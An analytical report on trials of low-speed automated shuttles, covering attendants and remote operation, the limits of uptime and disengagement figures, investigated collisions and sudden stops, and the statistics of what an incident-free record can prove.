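In *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), drivers who supervise Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system said the task needed a different form of attention from driving by hand. The system behaved inconsistently even on familiar roads, so they had to stay ready to take over. Early shuttles probably kept their attendants alert in the same way, by failing often. The Fairfax team suspected, but did not test, that attendants paid less attention on easy right turns, which would fit this account.

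Working conditions made the job harder. The attendants Zhong and colleagues studied sat on a spare seat with no backrest, and the screen showing the state of the sensors hung above their heads, so they could not easily watch it and the road at the same time. They described the constant vigilance as stressful. Attendants also did not act in time to prevent some crashes.

### Moving the attendant off the vehicle

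The savings sponsors hoped for depended on removing the attendant, so many developers plan to move the job to a control room. Grab's chief executive, Anthony Tan, has suggested that some of the company's drivers could become remote safety operators, according to VnExpress' *Grab CEO Anthony Tan urges drivers to upskill*. The Virginia Tech team concluded from its shuttle trial that remote systems were not yet mature enough to replace the person on board.

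Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements*, explain that a Level 4 vehicle must bring itself to a safe stop when it meets a situation it cannot handle. A remote operator then has to get it moving again.

A remote operator can help a vehicle in two broad ways. In remote driving, the operator steers the vehicle over a mobile connection, typically with a wheel, pedals and video. Connection delays make this difficult, and the operator has a poorer sense of the surroundings than someone on board. In remote assistance, the vehicle still drives itself and the operator helps it with a decision, for example by marking out a path round a parked van or confirming that a detected obstacle is only steam. This takes less effort and works better over a slow connection, but it is mainly suited to vehicles that have already stopped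 or can wait.

Remote assistance could therefore replace much of the work that shuttle attendants did at stop signs and behind parked cars, but it could not resolve every failure. Brecht and colleagues cite an analysis of 2,629 disengagements reported by companies testing automated vehicles in California in 2020 and 2021. About 79% had causes that a remote operator might resolve, such as faulty object detection or path planning. About 10% came from actuators or software components, which a remote operator could not fix. Most of the vehicles were not shuttles, so the proportions for a shuttle service could be quite different.

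Dangerous errors are harder to catch from a distance. A vehicle can request help only when its software detects a problem, and the shuttle that crushed the cone had detected nothing wrong when it moved off. To catch such an error, a remote operator would have to watch that vehicle continuously and react within a second or so despite the delay. Each vehicle would then need its own operator, which would eliminate the saving in wages.

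If operators respond only to calls, the saving depends on how often the calls come. Suppose each shuttle needs help twice an hour, for three minutes at a time. Ten shuttles would fill an operator's hour, and in practice some would sit in the road waiting. If each shuttle needed help once in ten hours, the same person could look after dozens. A company can't work out its staffing or costs without knowing how often its shuttles need help in regular service.

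Calls may also come all at once, since a snowfall or a failed mobile network would stop every shuttle in the area. On Treasure Island, shuttles kept losing their signal near one stop, and the attendant on board could restart them. A remote operator would also have needed a mobile connection to reach them.

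## What uptime, autonomy percentages and disengagement counts show

Remote staffing depends on how often a shuttle needs help in regular service, but trial sponsors rarely published that figure. They usually published some mix of uptime, the percentage of time in automated mode, and the number of disengagements.

Uptime is service delivered divided by service scheduled, in hours or in runs. It measures only whether the shuttle ran, so an attendant who drove by hand all day could keep it at 100%. The autonomy percentage is the share of operating time in which the software was driving, so a week in the workshop does not lower it. A disengagement count means little without the number of trips, hours or miles over which the disengagements happened.

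### North Carolina's three trials

Searcy and Good give enough raw counts from three of North Carolina's trials for readers to redo the calculations. Each trial used one shuttle on weekdays.

| | Wright Brothers memorial, 2021 | Cary, 2023 | UNC Charlotte, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips | 809 | 494 | 825 |
| Hours run, of hours scheduled | 279.0 of 384.0 | 331.3 of 384.0 | 625.4 of 735.5 |
| Uptime | 72.7% | 86.3% | 85.0% |
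| Disengagements | 620 | 179 | 267 |
| Time in automated mode | 87.0% | 98.3% | 91.0% |
| Average speed | 5.2 mph | 5.4 mph | 6.2 mph |

The uptime percentages match the hours. The state's first trial, on a university campus in Raleigh, did much worse. Its shuttle ran for 79 of 152 scheduled hours (52%) and gave a full day's service on only three of 19 days. The state has no disengagement count for that trial.

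Uptime does not show how the lost hours were spread. The Wright Brothers shuttle had the lowest uptime of the three, but it gave complete service on 46 of 64 scheduled days, compared with 28 of 64 for the Cary shuttle. The memorial lost ten whole days, including a week spent waiting for a battery cable from France. Cary lost only three whole days but part of the service on 33 others. A commuter might well prefer the memorial's pattern, since a shuttle that is out of service all day is easier to plan around than one that may stop in the afternoon. However, the memorial's day counts do not fit well with its hours of service, because 46 full days of six hours come to 276 hours, which leaves only three hours for the eight days of partial service.

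### How many trips needed help

Dividing the hours run by the number of disengagements gives the average time between them. At the memorial, 279 hours (16,740 minutes) and 620 disengagements give an average of 27 minutes. The same calculation gives 111 minutes for Cary and 141 minutes for Charlotte.

For a transit agency the more useful question is how many trips had no disengagement at all. If D is the number of disengagements and T the number of trips, the memorial's D/T is 620/809, or 0.77 per trip. That does not mean 77% of trips had one, because some trips will have had two or three. If disengagements fall at random, so that one makes another neither more nor less likely, then

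share of trips with no disengagement = e^(−D/T)

where e is about 2.718. The table applies this to all three trials. The floor in its third row is the share of clean trips if no trip had more than one disengagement.

| | Wright Brothers memorial | Cary | UNC Charlotte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagements per trip (D/T) | 0.77 | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| Trips with none, if they fall at random | 46% | 70% | 72% |
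| Lowest possible share of trips with none | 23% | 64% | 68% |
| Manual driving per disengagement | 3.5 minutes | 1.9 minutes | 12.6 minutes |

Disengagements were probably not spread randomly across trips. On a day of roadworks or poor signal, the automation may drop out several times on one trip, which leaves fewer disengagements for the other trips. This clustering would raise the shares in the second row. A permanent trouble spot has the opposite effect. If the shuttle fails at the same junction on every loop, nearly every trip has a disengagement, and the true share moves towards the floor. Finding the true share would require a log of which trip each disengagement happened on.

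In Cary, the software drove 98.3% of the time, and the attendant probably had to take over on up to three trips in ten. The two figures are compatible because the autonomy percentage depends on how long each spell of manual driving lasts. If that percentage is a share of operating hours, attendants drove manually for about 5.6 hours in total, or less than two minutes per disengagement. Had each takeover lasted ten seconds, about 2,000 of them, or four per trip, would have produced the same 98.3%.

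That difference matters a great deal once there is no attendant on board. A shuttle with an attendant loses two minutes when the automation disengages. A driverless one stops in the road until a remote operator responds, and it hardly matters how long the manual driving would have lasted. Even a trip with no disengagements in this calculation may have needed a person, because attendants' button presses at stop signs and left turns were not counted.

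The hours also include a lot of time when the shuttle was not covering the route. At 5.4 mph, Cary's 1.6-mile loop takes about 18 minutes, but the shuttle made one trip for every 40 minutes in service. It presumably spent much of the rest standing at stops. Waiting with the automation switched on adds to automated time and lengthens the average gap between disengagements. Counting only the minutes needed to drive each loop at the average speed reduces the average gap from 111 minutes to about 49 in Cary, from 141 to 66 in Charlotte, and from 27 to 23 at the memorial, assuming every trip was a full loop.

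Multiplying uptime by the autonomy percentage gives a rough measure of how much of the schedule the shuttles ran autonomously: 63% at the memorial, 85% in Cary and 77% in Charlotte. These figures are lower than 87.0%, 98.3% and 91.0%, and closer to what a sponsor would want to know.

### One service with three uptimes

Treasure Island's evaluation shows how much uptime depends on the unit of measurement. The project's goal was an average uptime of 95% a month, and the Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency compared the service with its plan by runs, miles and hours. The daily plan was 22 runs of 1.5 miles each, or 33 miles, and ten hours of shuttle time.

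| Reporting month, 2023 | By runs | By miles | By hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 August to 15 September | 30% | 35% | 38% |
| 16 September to 15 October | 94% | 96% | 112% |
| 16 October to 15 November | 88% | 89% | 104% |
| 16 November to 10 December | 106% | 103% | 117% |
| Whole trial | 78% | 79% | 91% |
| Months that met the 95% goal | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The shuttles completed 1,973 of 2,537 planned runs. They used about 32 minutes of shuttle time for each completed run instead of the planned 27. The extra minutes add to the hours logged, so the service looks better measured by hours than by completed runs, which are what matter to passengers.

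Much of the slowness came from the stops. The shuttles stood for about two minutes at each one, while the agency estimated that a city bus with so few passengers would need ten seconds. Attendants used the time to answer riders' questions and send status reports to Beep's control centre. Between stops, the shuttles averaged 4 to 5 mph, and a full loop took about as long as walking it.

Uptime can exceed 100% because the plan assumed that two shuttles would overlap for only one hour a day. In the last month they ran 281 hours against 240 planned, so they evidently overlapped for longer. The evaluation's text gives the highest monthly figure as 102%, but the correct figure is 106% (560 runs against 528 planned), as its table shows. The error appears in both the draft and the final version, which the agency's board approved on 25 June 2024, according to SFCTA.

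The choice of denominator makes more difference than the slip. The last reporting month was due to end on 15 December, but the agency stopped counting planned runs when the service ended on the 10th. The 560 runs that month were 85% of those planned for a full month, and the trial's 1,973 runs were about a third of those planned for the original nine months. The agency's method is suitable for judging how well the operator ran the service while the road layout allowed one, but not for estimating how much service a town would have received. The 32 surplus runs in the last month also count towards the overall 78%, though they did not help passengers who waited for a shuttle in August.

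The published averages for waiting time have a similar gap. The operator aimed to run a shuttle every 27 minutes, but did so consistently only in the last month. The Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency left known disruptions that caused intervals of 80 minutes or more out of its average interval between shuttles. That is reasonable for describing a normal day, but it excludes the waits most likely to put passengers off.

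### Treasure Island's disengagements

Attendants on Treasure Island recorded 358 disengagements, or 0.18 per run. If these were spread randomly across runs, about 83% of runs had none. Another vehicle too close to the shuttle's path was involved in 57% of the disengagements, and many of these happened beside a fire station and on a narrow street full of parked cars.

The monthly disengagement counts were 36, 101, 137 and 84, but most of that variation reflects how much the shuttles drove. The rates per 100 miles were 10, 11, 15 and 10, so only the third month, when there were roadworks on the route, stands out. The evaluation suggests that a rising frequency of disengagements may explain why the shuttles' average speed fell every month, from 5.0 to 4.4 mph. The rates don't support this very well, since in the last month the rate was back where it started and the speed was at its lowest.

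### Beside an ordinary bus

Treasure Island also had a regular bus, San Francisco's number 25, and a federal grant required the Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency to compare it with the shuttle. In 2023 the bus delivered 22,250 of its 22,281 scheduled hours, or 99.9%, against 91% for the shuttle. The bus lost 31 hours in a year, while the shuttle lost a net 103 hours in four months on a schedule about one nineteenth the size. Hours were the only measure available for both services, and also the measure that favoured the shuttle most.

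The agency attributed the difference largely to the size of the bus fleet, reasonably, since a large operator has spare drivers and buses. On Treasure Island, attendants sometimes called in sick or missed a shift, which could cancel a whole day's service. When only one shuttle was working, the breaks that state law requires left a gap in the timetable. These losses had nothing to do with automation, but all three shuttles also had lidar faults, which caused further losses.

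Like uptime, cost depends on the unit used to measure it. The shuttle cost about $255 per hour of service and the city's buses about $265, but per mile the shuttle cost $89 and the buses $34, because the shuttle covered less than three miles in an average hour, stops included. The shuttle's figures are based only on the operator's bill of $267,296 and leave out the agency's staff and capital costs. That bill works out to about $227 for each of the 1,177 boardings. The bus carried around 1,100 passengers on a weekday and the shuttle 12, but the bus also goes to downtown San Francisco, so the comparison is of little use for judging automation.

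The shuttle on the Charlotte campus made 825 trips and carried 565 people. Searcy and Good found that it offered no advantage in time or connections over the campus's buses and other ways of getting around.

### The same shuttles on two routes

In the summer of 2021, Beep ran two Olli shuttles for the National Park Service at Canyon Village in Yellowstone National Park. Cregger, Mahavier and colleagues (2022) report in *Automation in Our Parks* that the shuttles ran for 1,084 of 1,512 scheduled hours, an uptime of 72%. Snow and a burst water main had already cut the plan from 100 days to 84. Both shuttles gave full service all day on 38 of those 84 days. Losses of this size were not unusual. The Orlando trial, for example, lost nearly a third of its scheduled hours.

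The Yellowstone shuttles used up their batteries faster than expected, especially with the air conditioning on, so staff replaced the planned two shifts with three shifts of three hours, separated by charging breaks of two and a half hours. This spread nine scheduled hours between 7 a.m. and 9 p.m. An operator can reach 100% uptime on such a timetable and still have no shuttle running at 11 a.m. Attendants also often held a shuttle at Canyon Village until it filled up, and this standing time counted as service. As a result, the two vehicles bunched together, and at least one group of riders had a long wait at the campground.

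Yellowstone is most useful for its disengagements, because the same two shuttles ran on two routes. The Lodge Route linked hotel buildings with the main parking area. In mid-July the service moved to the Campground Route, which had more ordinary road and less car park. Cregger and colleagues compared four days of full service on each:

| | Lodge Route | Campground Route |
|---|---|---|
| Disengagements per day, both shuttles | 42.5 | 6.8 |
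| Running time between disengagements | 25 minutes | 159 minutes |

The second row assumes that each of the two shuttles ran its scheduled nine hours a day, 18 hours in total. The two routes differ more than North Carolina's best and worst trials, which ranged from 27 to 141 minutes and involved two makes of shuttle at three sites. A sponsor who saw only the two rates might have concluded that one shuttle was six times as good as the other.

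The comparison is rough because it rests on eight days, and the campground days came late in August, when the attendants had more practice. Cregger and colleagues could not say exactly why the rates differed. Most of the Lodge Route's disengagements happened near the lodges, though, and the shuttles seemed to perform better on roads than in car parks, where people and vehicles move unpredictably.

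A system error also destroyed every disengagement record for June. The trial's 2,544 trips include June but its surviving total of 478 disengagements does not, so dividing them gives a misleading 0.19 disengagements per trip, about the same as on Treasure Island. The shuttles recorded 257 disengagements on the Lodge Route between 3 and 12 July alone. At that rate, the 22 missing days in June would add about 565 and more than double the total, though this estimate can no longer be checked.

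### Why the counts cannot rank trials

Treasure Island had the longest time between disengagements, at 176 minutes, and the Wright Brothers memorial had the shortest, but this does not establish that their shuttles were the best and worst. Judging by Yellowstone, the route alone may account for a difference of this size. Definitions also vary. Cregger and colleagues included takeovers that the attendant started, while the Treasure Island evaluation defines a disengagement as the vehicle giving up automated mode and requesting manual operation. However, the Treasure Island log has a category for attendants who drove off the approved path, which suggests that the people filling it in did not apply the definition strictly. The agency also excluded events during testing, outside operating hours or off the route.

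Even a strict definition of disengagement would miss some human help. The manual detours in Fairfax County would count under almost any definition. Whether the gentle stops there would count depends on whether the attendant left automated mode to make them, or whether anyone recorded them.

The disengagement count also depends on attendants' habits, and more manual driving can lower it. An attendant who drove the entire route by hand would record no disengagements. On a hypothetical 20-minute loop with four awkward places, one attendant lets the shuttle attempt all four and drives for a minute at each of the two where it fails. A more cautious attendant takes over before the first place and hands back control after the last, six minutes later. The cautious attendant records one disengagement per loop and the other records two, although the software drove only 70% of the time with the cautious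 attendant and 90% with the other.

The two North Carolina trials rank differently depending on the measure. Charlotte's shuttle went longer between disengagements than Cary's, 141 minutes against 111, but Cary's had the higher share of automated time, 98.3% against 91.0%. Manual driving in Charlotte averaged 12.6 minutes per disengagement, more than six times as long as in Cary. Charlotte's trouble with satellite signals may explain the longer manual driving, since a shuttle that loses its position needs a human driver until the signal returns, but the totals alone aren't enough to confirm this.

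These objections apply to comparisons between trials. Within a single trial, where the route, definition and team stay the same, a change in the rate is more informative, as the roadworks month on Treasure Island suggests. Even then, the rate can fall because the attendants have learned when to step in early.

### Who recorded the figures

Most of these numbers came from the shuttle companies themselves. In North Carolina, the operators sent the state weekly or monthly reports on ridership, hours, speed, automated time and disengagements. The state surveyed riders, and its staff recorded observations when they visited or rode the shuttle. Searcy and Good advise future sponsors to have operators collect such data automatically, because manual records are more likely to be late, incomplete or inconsistent.

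In the Treasure Island trial, equipment on the vehicles logged movement and location, which gave the agency its miles, hours and speeds. Attendants recorded everything else by hand, including passenger numbers, the causes of disengagements and the reasons for lost service. Beep had no way to record how many people used each stop when the trial began, and didn't have a reliable one until the second month.

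The count of completed runs came from the weekly reports and the mileage came from the vehicles, so an outsider can check one against the other. The 1,973 runs of 1.5 miles make 2,960 miles, which is within 2% of the 3,015 miles the vehicles logged. The agency had reason to want such a check, because its contract tied payment to milestones and set target levels of service. There is no sign in these figures that Beep inflated the runs. The causes of the disengagements have no second source, and an attendant who had to choose between "obstacle detection" and "other road users" could easily have picked either.

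The records from Yellowstone were weaker. Beep gave the federal evaluators spreadsheets, and the park's internet connection was so poor that staff had to mail hard drives to the company's office. About one in nine disengagements had coordinates off the route. The evaluators had no data on how long the shuttles waited at stops and could only roughly estimate their speed, at about 3 to 4 mph.

Beep's own public total was different again, at 4,000 vehicle trips (Allinson, 2021, *Beep and Local Motors gives 10,000 passengers shuttle rides at Yellowstone*), compared with 2,544 in the federal evaluation. The passenger totals agree almost exactly. Beep may have counted trips differently, for example by treating each leg of a loop as one, which would be legitimate but would change the reliability figure. The same number of disengagements over 4,000 trips gives a rate per trip about a third lower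 than over 2,544.

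## Collisions, suspensions and what a clean record proves

Collisions left better records than disengagements because regulators and crash investigators sometimes gathered their own evidence. The known collisions show how a shuttle, its attendant and the people around it can fail together, but there were too few to give more than a rough idea of how often that will happen.

### A reversing truck in Las Vegas

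The most closely investigated shuttle collision took place in Las Vegas on 8 November 2017, the first day that a Navya Arma run by Keolis carried passengers there. Keolis had tested the vehicle for three weeks on a 0.6-mile loop with only right turns. The National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, studied the shuttle's video and interviewed those involved. Its report, *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle* (2019), describes the events almost second by second.

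The shuttle was driving itself, with seven passengers and an attendant on board, when a delivery truck ahead began reversing into an alley. The shuttle's sensors detected the truck at 45 metres. The shuttle began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about three metres away, as programmed. Just before it stopped, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution. The truck kept reversing while the attendant and passengers waved and the attendant hit the window with his palm. The truck's front tyre struck the shuttle's bodywork 11 seconds after the shuttle had stopped, but nobody was hurt.

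The truck driver had seen the shuttle and assumed it would stop a reasonable distance away. He then looked away from it, at a pedestrian in the alley. Police cited him for reversing into an exit-only alley.

A bus driver in the same position could have sounded the horn or perhaps backed away, but the attendant could do neither quickly because the horn and steering were on a handheld controller in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. The emergency button cut the motor and applied the brakes, so it could only hold the shuttle where it was. The attendant told investigators that he had thought of switching to manual mode but had very little time, and Keolis did not intend that mode for emergencies. Yet when Keolis applied to import the vehicle, it had told NHTSA that its attendants would be in a position to take control if needed. Staff at Navya's control centre in Lyon could watch the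 shuttle's cameras live, but network delay made it unsafe to drive the shuttle from France.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the collision was the truck driver reversing in the expectation that the shuttle would leave him enough room. The one contributing cause it named was that the attendant was not in a position to take manual control. Keolis then told attendants to take out the controller at the start of each trip and keep it available throughout.

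Some truckers' advocates rejected the finding. An opinion piece in the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking objected that drivers might now be held responsible for their encounters with driverless vehicles. The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and the police citation supports its view of the truck driver. The finding is weaker because it does not address the software. The shuttle stopped as its designers intended, but it could then do nothing about a vehicle that was still approaching. The designers had left that to the attendant, who had no horn.

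In a similar collision in Gothenburg, Sweden, in June 2021, a pickup reversed out of a parking space into a Navya shuttle that was driving itself at about 10 mph. According to Keolis's report to the Swedish regulator, summarised in The Machine Record's *A reversing pickup hit Keolis's Navya autonomous shuttle*, the attendant stopped the shuttle by hand and the pickup's driver accepted responsibility. In May 2026 a tram rear-ended another self-driving bus in the city on the bus's second passenger trip (Speed 2026, *Gothenburg's self-driving bus trammed on day one*).

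### Two incidents in eight days on Treasure Island

On 16 August 2023, during a demonstration run before the public launch on Treasure Island, a shuttle leaving a stop ran over the kerb. The Treasure Island Mobility Management Agency reports that the rear lidar was badly calibrated. Beep recalibrated it and added a test loop before each day's service.

A week later, a car rolled through a stop sign and turned left into the path of another shuttle carrying an attendant but no passengers. Beep found that the shuttle had tracked the car and braked hard before the collision, but the attendant had failed to press the emergency stop button. The damage to both vehicles was cosmetic.

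Pressing the emergency stop button might have made little difference, since the shuttle was already braking hard. In Las Vegas the attendant did press it, and the truck still hit the shuttle. An emergency stop helps most when the shuttle is about to run into something, and much less when another vehicle is moving toward it.

The agency suspended the service for 18 days while Beep changed its procedures and tested the vehicle. The timetable for those days contained 396 runs, equal to about 70% of the trial's total shortfall of 564 runs against its plan. The agency had no standard procedure for returning a vehicle to service after an incident, and it wrote one during the trial.

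### Two accounts of a collision in Vienna

Vienna's transport operator began carrying passengers in two Navya shuttles in June 2019. On 18 July a pedestrian of about 30 suffered a minor knee injury in a collision with one of them. According to Insurance Journal's *Driverless Bus Hits Pedestrian in Vienna, Halting Trials* (2019), which relied on the Austrian state broadcaster, the shuttle was travelling at 12 km/h (7.5 mph) when it struck her. In The Local (2019), a spokeswoman for the operator, citing witnesses, said that the woman was wearing headphones and looking at her phone, and that she walked into the shuttle, which then stopped by itself. Both reports mention a supervisor on board but do not describe any action the supervisor took.

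The operator halted the trial and resumed it after an investigation. PTV Group, which sells traffic software to cities, reports that the investigation found the shuttle had reacted correctly. It had sounded its horn and stopped 1.6 seconds after detecting the woman.

Those figures are consistent with both accounts. A shuttle that brakes evenly from 12 km/h to a halt in 1.6 seconds covers about 2.7 metres, and a person at normal walking pace covers about 2.2 metres in the same time, so the two could have collided while both were moving. A finding that the shuttle followed its rules does not settle whether it should have been designed to slow earlier for someone walking towards its path without looking up.

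Official records add little. *Testberichte (Zeiraum 2016-2021)* (2020), a collection of test reports from Austria's Bundesministerium für Klimaschutz, lists one accident for this trial in 2019 and one in a report for 2020, which may be the same event. The ministry published what the testing organisations sent in and accepted no responsibility for its accuracy.

### Sudden stops

On 20 February 2020, an EZ10 shuttle was driving itself through the Linden neighbourhood of Columbus, Ohio, at 7.1 mph when it stopped abruptly without hitting anything. It was carrying two passengers and an attendant, according to WOSU Public Media (2020), and one passenger fell from her seat to the floor and suffered minor injuries.

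Smart Columbus' *Putting Safety Management Plan into Practice* (2024) gives the city programme's account of the cause. The EZ10 could keep moving only while every condition in its "safety chain" held. EasyMile found that the steering had deviated slightly, as if a steering wheel had slipped in a driver's hands, which broke one of these conditions. The programme had carried out 115 tests and exercises before launch.

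Five days after the fall, NHTSA suspended passenger service on 16 EasyMile shuttles in ten states, though the vehicles could still drive without passengers. Insurance Journal (2020) reports that the regulator wanted to examine both the technology and how operators ran it. EasyMile replied that the shuttle had made an emergency stop "as it is programmed to do for safety", and later titled its own account *Low Speed Emergency Stop for Safety Triggers Partial US Suspension*.

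EasyMile was right that the software had followed its rules. But the company then relaxed those rules, within its safety limits, so that the shuttles would make fewer sudden stops. That change is hard to reconcile with the view that the original stop was simply the system working as it should.

NHTSA let the shuttles return after EasyMile agreed to six corrective actions, including a software update, according to Fox Business' *US agency lets self-driving shuttle resume carrying people*. Operators had to fit seat belts, stop passengers from standing, put up signs, play a recorded warning about sudden stops and give attendants more training. About half the passengers typically stood, so the ban on standing greatly reduced the shuttle's capacity. Smart Columbus (2020) acknowledged that its adjustments would reduce sudden stops but not eliminate them.

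There had been earlier signs that sudden stops were a problem. When Salzburg Research, an Austrian institute, tried a Navya shuttle in the old town of Salzburg in 2016, passers-by repeatedly jumped in front of it to see whether it would stop, and it always did. It also stopped reliably but very abruptly for cyclists who crossed its path, the institute reported to the Austrian ministry. In July 2019 an EasyMile shuttle in Utah stopped suddenly, and a passenger fell against a grab bar and injured his face and head. Tests found no fault, only that the sensors had responded to some obstacle, Deseret News reports. The shuttle returned to service after 24 hours with a lower top speed, and the attendant began warning riders about sudden stops. The Las Vegas shuttle already had lap belts on all but three of its seats in 2017.

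A good attendant can correct many dangerous errors before they cause a collision, but cannot prevent injuries from a sudden stop, because passengers fall before anyone can react. Trial records should therefore be a better guide to these injuries than to collisions, provided operators report every fall.

### A crash under manual control

In 2021 an Olli shuttle crashed in Whitby, Ontario, causing serious injuries. A person was driving it, although early reports suggested that it was driving itself. The columnist Brad Templeton therefore called the crash "mostly a non-story" in *Two self-driving shuttle companies die in a week, but there's good news*, published on Brad Ideas.

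Leaving out manual driving is fair when judging the software, but passengers rode in the shuttle in both modes. On the Charlotte campus, attendants drove by hand for 9% of the operating time. If this kind of manual driving were ten times as dangerous per hour as automated driving, that 9% would account for about half of all injuries (0.09 × 10 = 0.90, against 0.91 × 1 for the rest). The factor of ten is invented, but the example shows how a small share of manual driving could cause a large share of injuries, so a trial's safety record should include both modes and report them separately.

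### Whose fault it was

| Incident | Who was driving | What went wrong | Where the fault lay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas, 2017 | Software | Truck reversed into the stationary shuttle | Truck driver; the attendant's lack of access to the controls contributed |
| Vienna, 2019 | Software | Shuttle and pedestrian made contact | Pedestrian, on the operator's account |
| Utah, 2019 | Software | Sudden stop for an unidentified obstacle | Disputed: EasyMile saw no malfunction |
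| Columbus, 2020 | Software | Sudden stop after a slight steering deviation | Automation, whose rules EasyMile then changed |
| Gothenburg, 2021 | Software | Pickup reversed into the shuttle | Pickup driver |
| Whitby, 2021 | Attendant | Crash with serious injuries | Not the automation |
| Treasure Island, 16 August 2023 | Apparently software | Shuttle ran over a kerb | Lidar calibration |
| Treasure Island, 23 August 2023 | Software | Car failed to give way | Car driver; the attendant did not press the stop button |

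In most of these cases, the organisation that assigned fault had a stake in the finding. EasyMile diagnosed its own shuttle in Columbus, although the city also convened an independent panel to review the response. Beep assessed the Treasure Island collision, and Keolis reported the one in Gothenburg. Las Vegas is the exception, since NTSB investigators checked Navya's incident report against the video.

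The kerb strike shows how much the categories depend on what counts as part of the automated vehicle. The software steered the shuttle over the kerb because someone had calibrated its sensors badly and they gave it wrong positions. An engineer might file this under maintenance, but to a town buying a shuttle service it is a failure of the automated vehicle, because the sensors will need recalibrating for as long as the service runs.

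Sponsors' claims depend on such distinctions. The Jacksonville Transportation Authority's *JTA Celebrates One Year of NAVI Service* (2026) announced that the city's automated vans had covered more than 61,000 miles in automated mode without a safety incident "caused by the autonomous driving system". By that wording, most of the incidents in the table would not count. Jacksonville may have had no incidents of any kind, but the claim would also be true if several other drivers had run into its vans.

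Leaving out crashes caused by other people's mistakes is reasonable for finding faults in the software, but not for comparisons with human drivers, because their usual crash rates include crashes that were someone else's fault.

### What a record without incidents can rule out

Take the Jacksonville record at its best and assume that no such incident happened. To see what that proves, suppose incidents occur at random at an average rate of r per mile. The chance of driving n miles without one is

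P(no incidents in n miles) = e^(−rn)

A high rate makes a clean record unlikely. By convention, statisticians exclude any rate that would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time. Setting e^(−rn) equal to 0.05 gives rn = ln 20, or about 3.0, and therefore

highest rate not excluded ≈ 3/n

If a service runs n miles without an incident, the 95% upper bound on its incident rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For Jacksonville's 61,000 miles, the bound is about one incident per 20,000 miles. The true rate may be far lower, but vans that averaged one incident every 20,000 miles would still have had about a one-in-twenty chance of completing that first year without one.

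Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, of the American research institute RAND, made this argument familiar in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They started from the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that automated cars were at least that safe, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles (3 ÷ 0.0000000109) without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

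Measuring a rate takes far longer than bounding it. If a company counts k events, the relative margin of error on the rate is about 1.96/√k, so a margin of 20% requires about 96 events. At the human fatality rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles.

Police-recorded crashes are much more common than deaths. Kalra and Paddock put the US average at 190 per 100 million miles, or one per 526,000 miles. The table shows how likely vans would be to drive 61,000 miles without such a crash at that rate and at several others.

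| True rate | Chance of 61,000 miles without an incident |
|---|---|
| One per 10,000 miles | 0.2% |
| One per 20,000 miles | 5% |
| One per 61,000 miles | 37% |
| One per 526,000 miles (the US average for recorded crashes) | 89% |
| One per 5.26 million miles (ten times better than average) | 99% |

The clean record is good evidence against the worst rate in the table. It hardly distinguishes an average driver from one ten times safer, because either would probably have had a clean year. If the two seemed equally likely beforehand, the record would raise the odds in favor of the safer one only from 1:1 to about 1.1:1.

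Most shuttle trials covered far fewer miles. Even without a collision, the 1,200 miles driven at the Wright Brothers memorial could not rule out a rate of one collision per 400 miles. The CityMobil2 shuttles covered about 16,000 miles across seven European cities, and a collision-free record over that distance would rule out only rates above one per 5,400 miles. Arlington's officials told the National Academies that their shuttles had met the project's goals without significant safety incidents, but those shuttles never shared a road with cars.

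A collision does not make the estimate much more precise. The Treasure Island trial had one in about 3,000 logged miles, which is compatible with any rate between one per 640 miles and one per 59,000 miles, applying the same 5% test at each end. One scrape is not enough evidence to call those shuttles dangerous, just as having no collisions is not enough to call another trial's vehicles safe.

### How many shuttle-years it would take

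To show that shuttles had recorded crashes no more often than the average American driver, an operator would need about 1.6 million miles (3 × 526,000) without a recorded crash. Shuttles averaged 5 or 6 mph in the trials that Searcy and Good describe. The Las Vegas shuttle ran for 1,515 hours in its year-long programme, or about 7,600 miles at 5 mph.

At that pace, one shuttle would need about 210 years without a recorded crash, and a fleet of 20 would need more than ten. Even a shuttle that drove at its 12 mph limit for every hour of service would need 87 years. One crash would raise the necessary distance from three times 526,000 miles to about 4.7 times, or roughly 330 shuttle-years at the original pace.

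The human benchmark fits shuttles poorly. It dates from 2013 and covers all roads, including motorways. Town streets have more junctions and pedestrians per mile than motorways, so a fair benchmark may well have a higher crash rate but milder crashes. The national rate also counts a two-car crash once, though it appears in both vehicles' records. If every crash involved two vehicles, the average vehicle would have a crash every 263,000 miles, and the shuttle would need about 105 years instead of 210.

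Police never hear about many minor collisions, but NHTSA required the Las Vegas operator to report any crash within 24 hours. Comparing every scrape on a shuttle with only the recorded crashes of human drivers would make the shuttle look worse than it is. The best comparison would be with ordinary buses on the same streets, under the same reporting rule.

None of these corrections makes the distance short enough for a single trial to cover. Cutting the time from 210 years to 20 would require a benchmark crash rate more than ten times the national average.

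### Ways to shorten the wait

Researchers can assess safety without waiting for crashes by counting milder events, simulating dangerous ones or using evidence from elsewhere. These methods give an answer sooner, but each relies on an assumption that the trial itself has not shown to be true.

Milder events are more common than collisions. NHTSA's letter for Las Vegas required the operator to report near misses and difficult cases as well as crashes. If the events occurred independently, Treasure Island's 358 disengagements give their rate to within about 10%, and Fairfax's 41 safety-critical events give theirs to within about 31%. Converting these rates into collision rates also requires knowing what share of the milder events end in a collision. None of the 41 in Fairfax did, but by the rule of three again, that share could still be as high as 3/41, or about 7%.

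The share also depends on the attendant, who was there partly to keep it low, and it can change with the software. After Columbus, EasyMile relaxed its rules to reduce sudden stops. To anyone using emergency stops as a warning sign for collisions, the shuttles would have appeared safer, although relaxing a rule that makes a vehicle stop cannot by itself make it less likely to hit something.

Simulation can produce any number of rare events, including ones too dangerous to stage, but the results depend on how the simulated people behave. In a simulation of the Las Vegas collision, a driver who checked the mirrors and stopped for a stationary vehicle would not have hit the shuttle. The real driver had seen the shuttle, assumed it would leave him room and looked the other way for several seconds. Engineers can add a driver like him once they have seen one, so simulation is better for testing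 for known kinds of crash than for estimating how often crashes of all kinds will happen.

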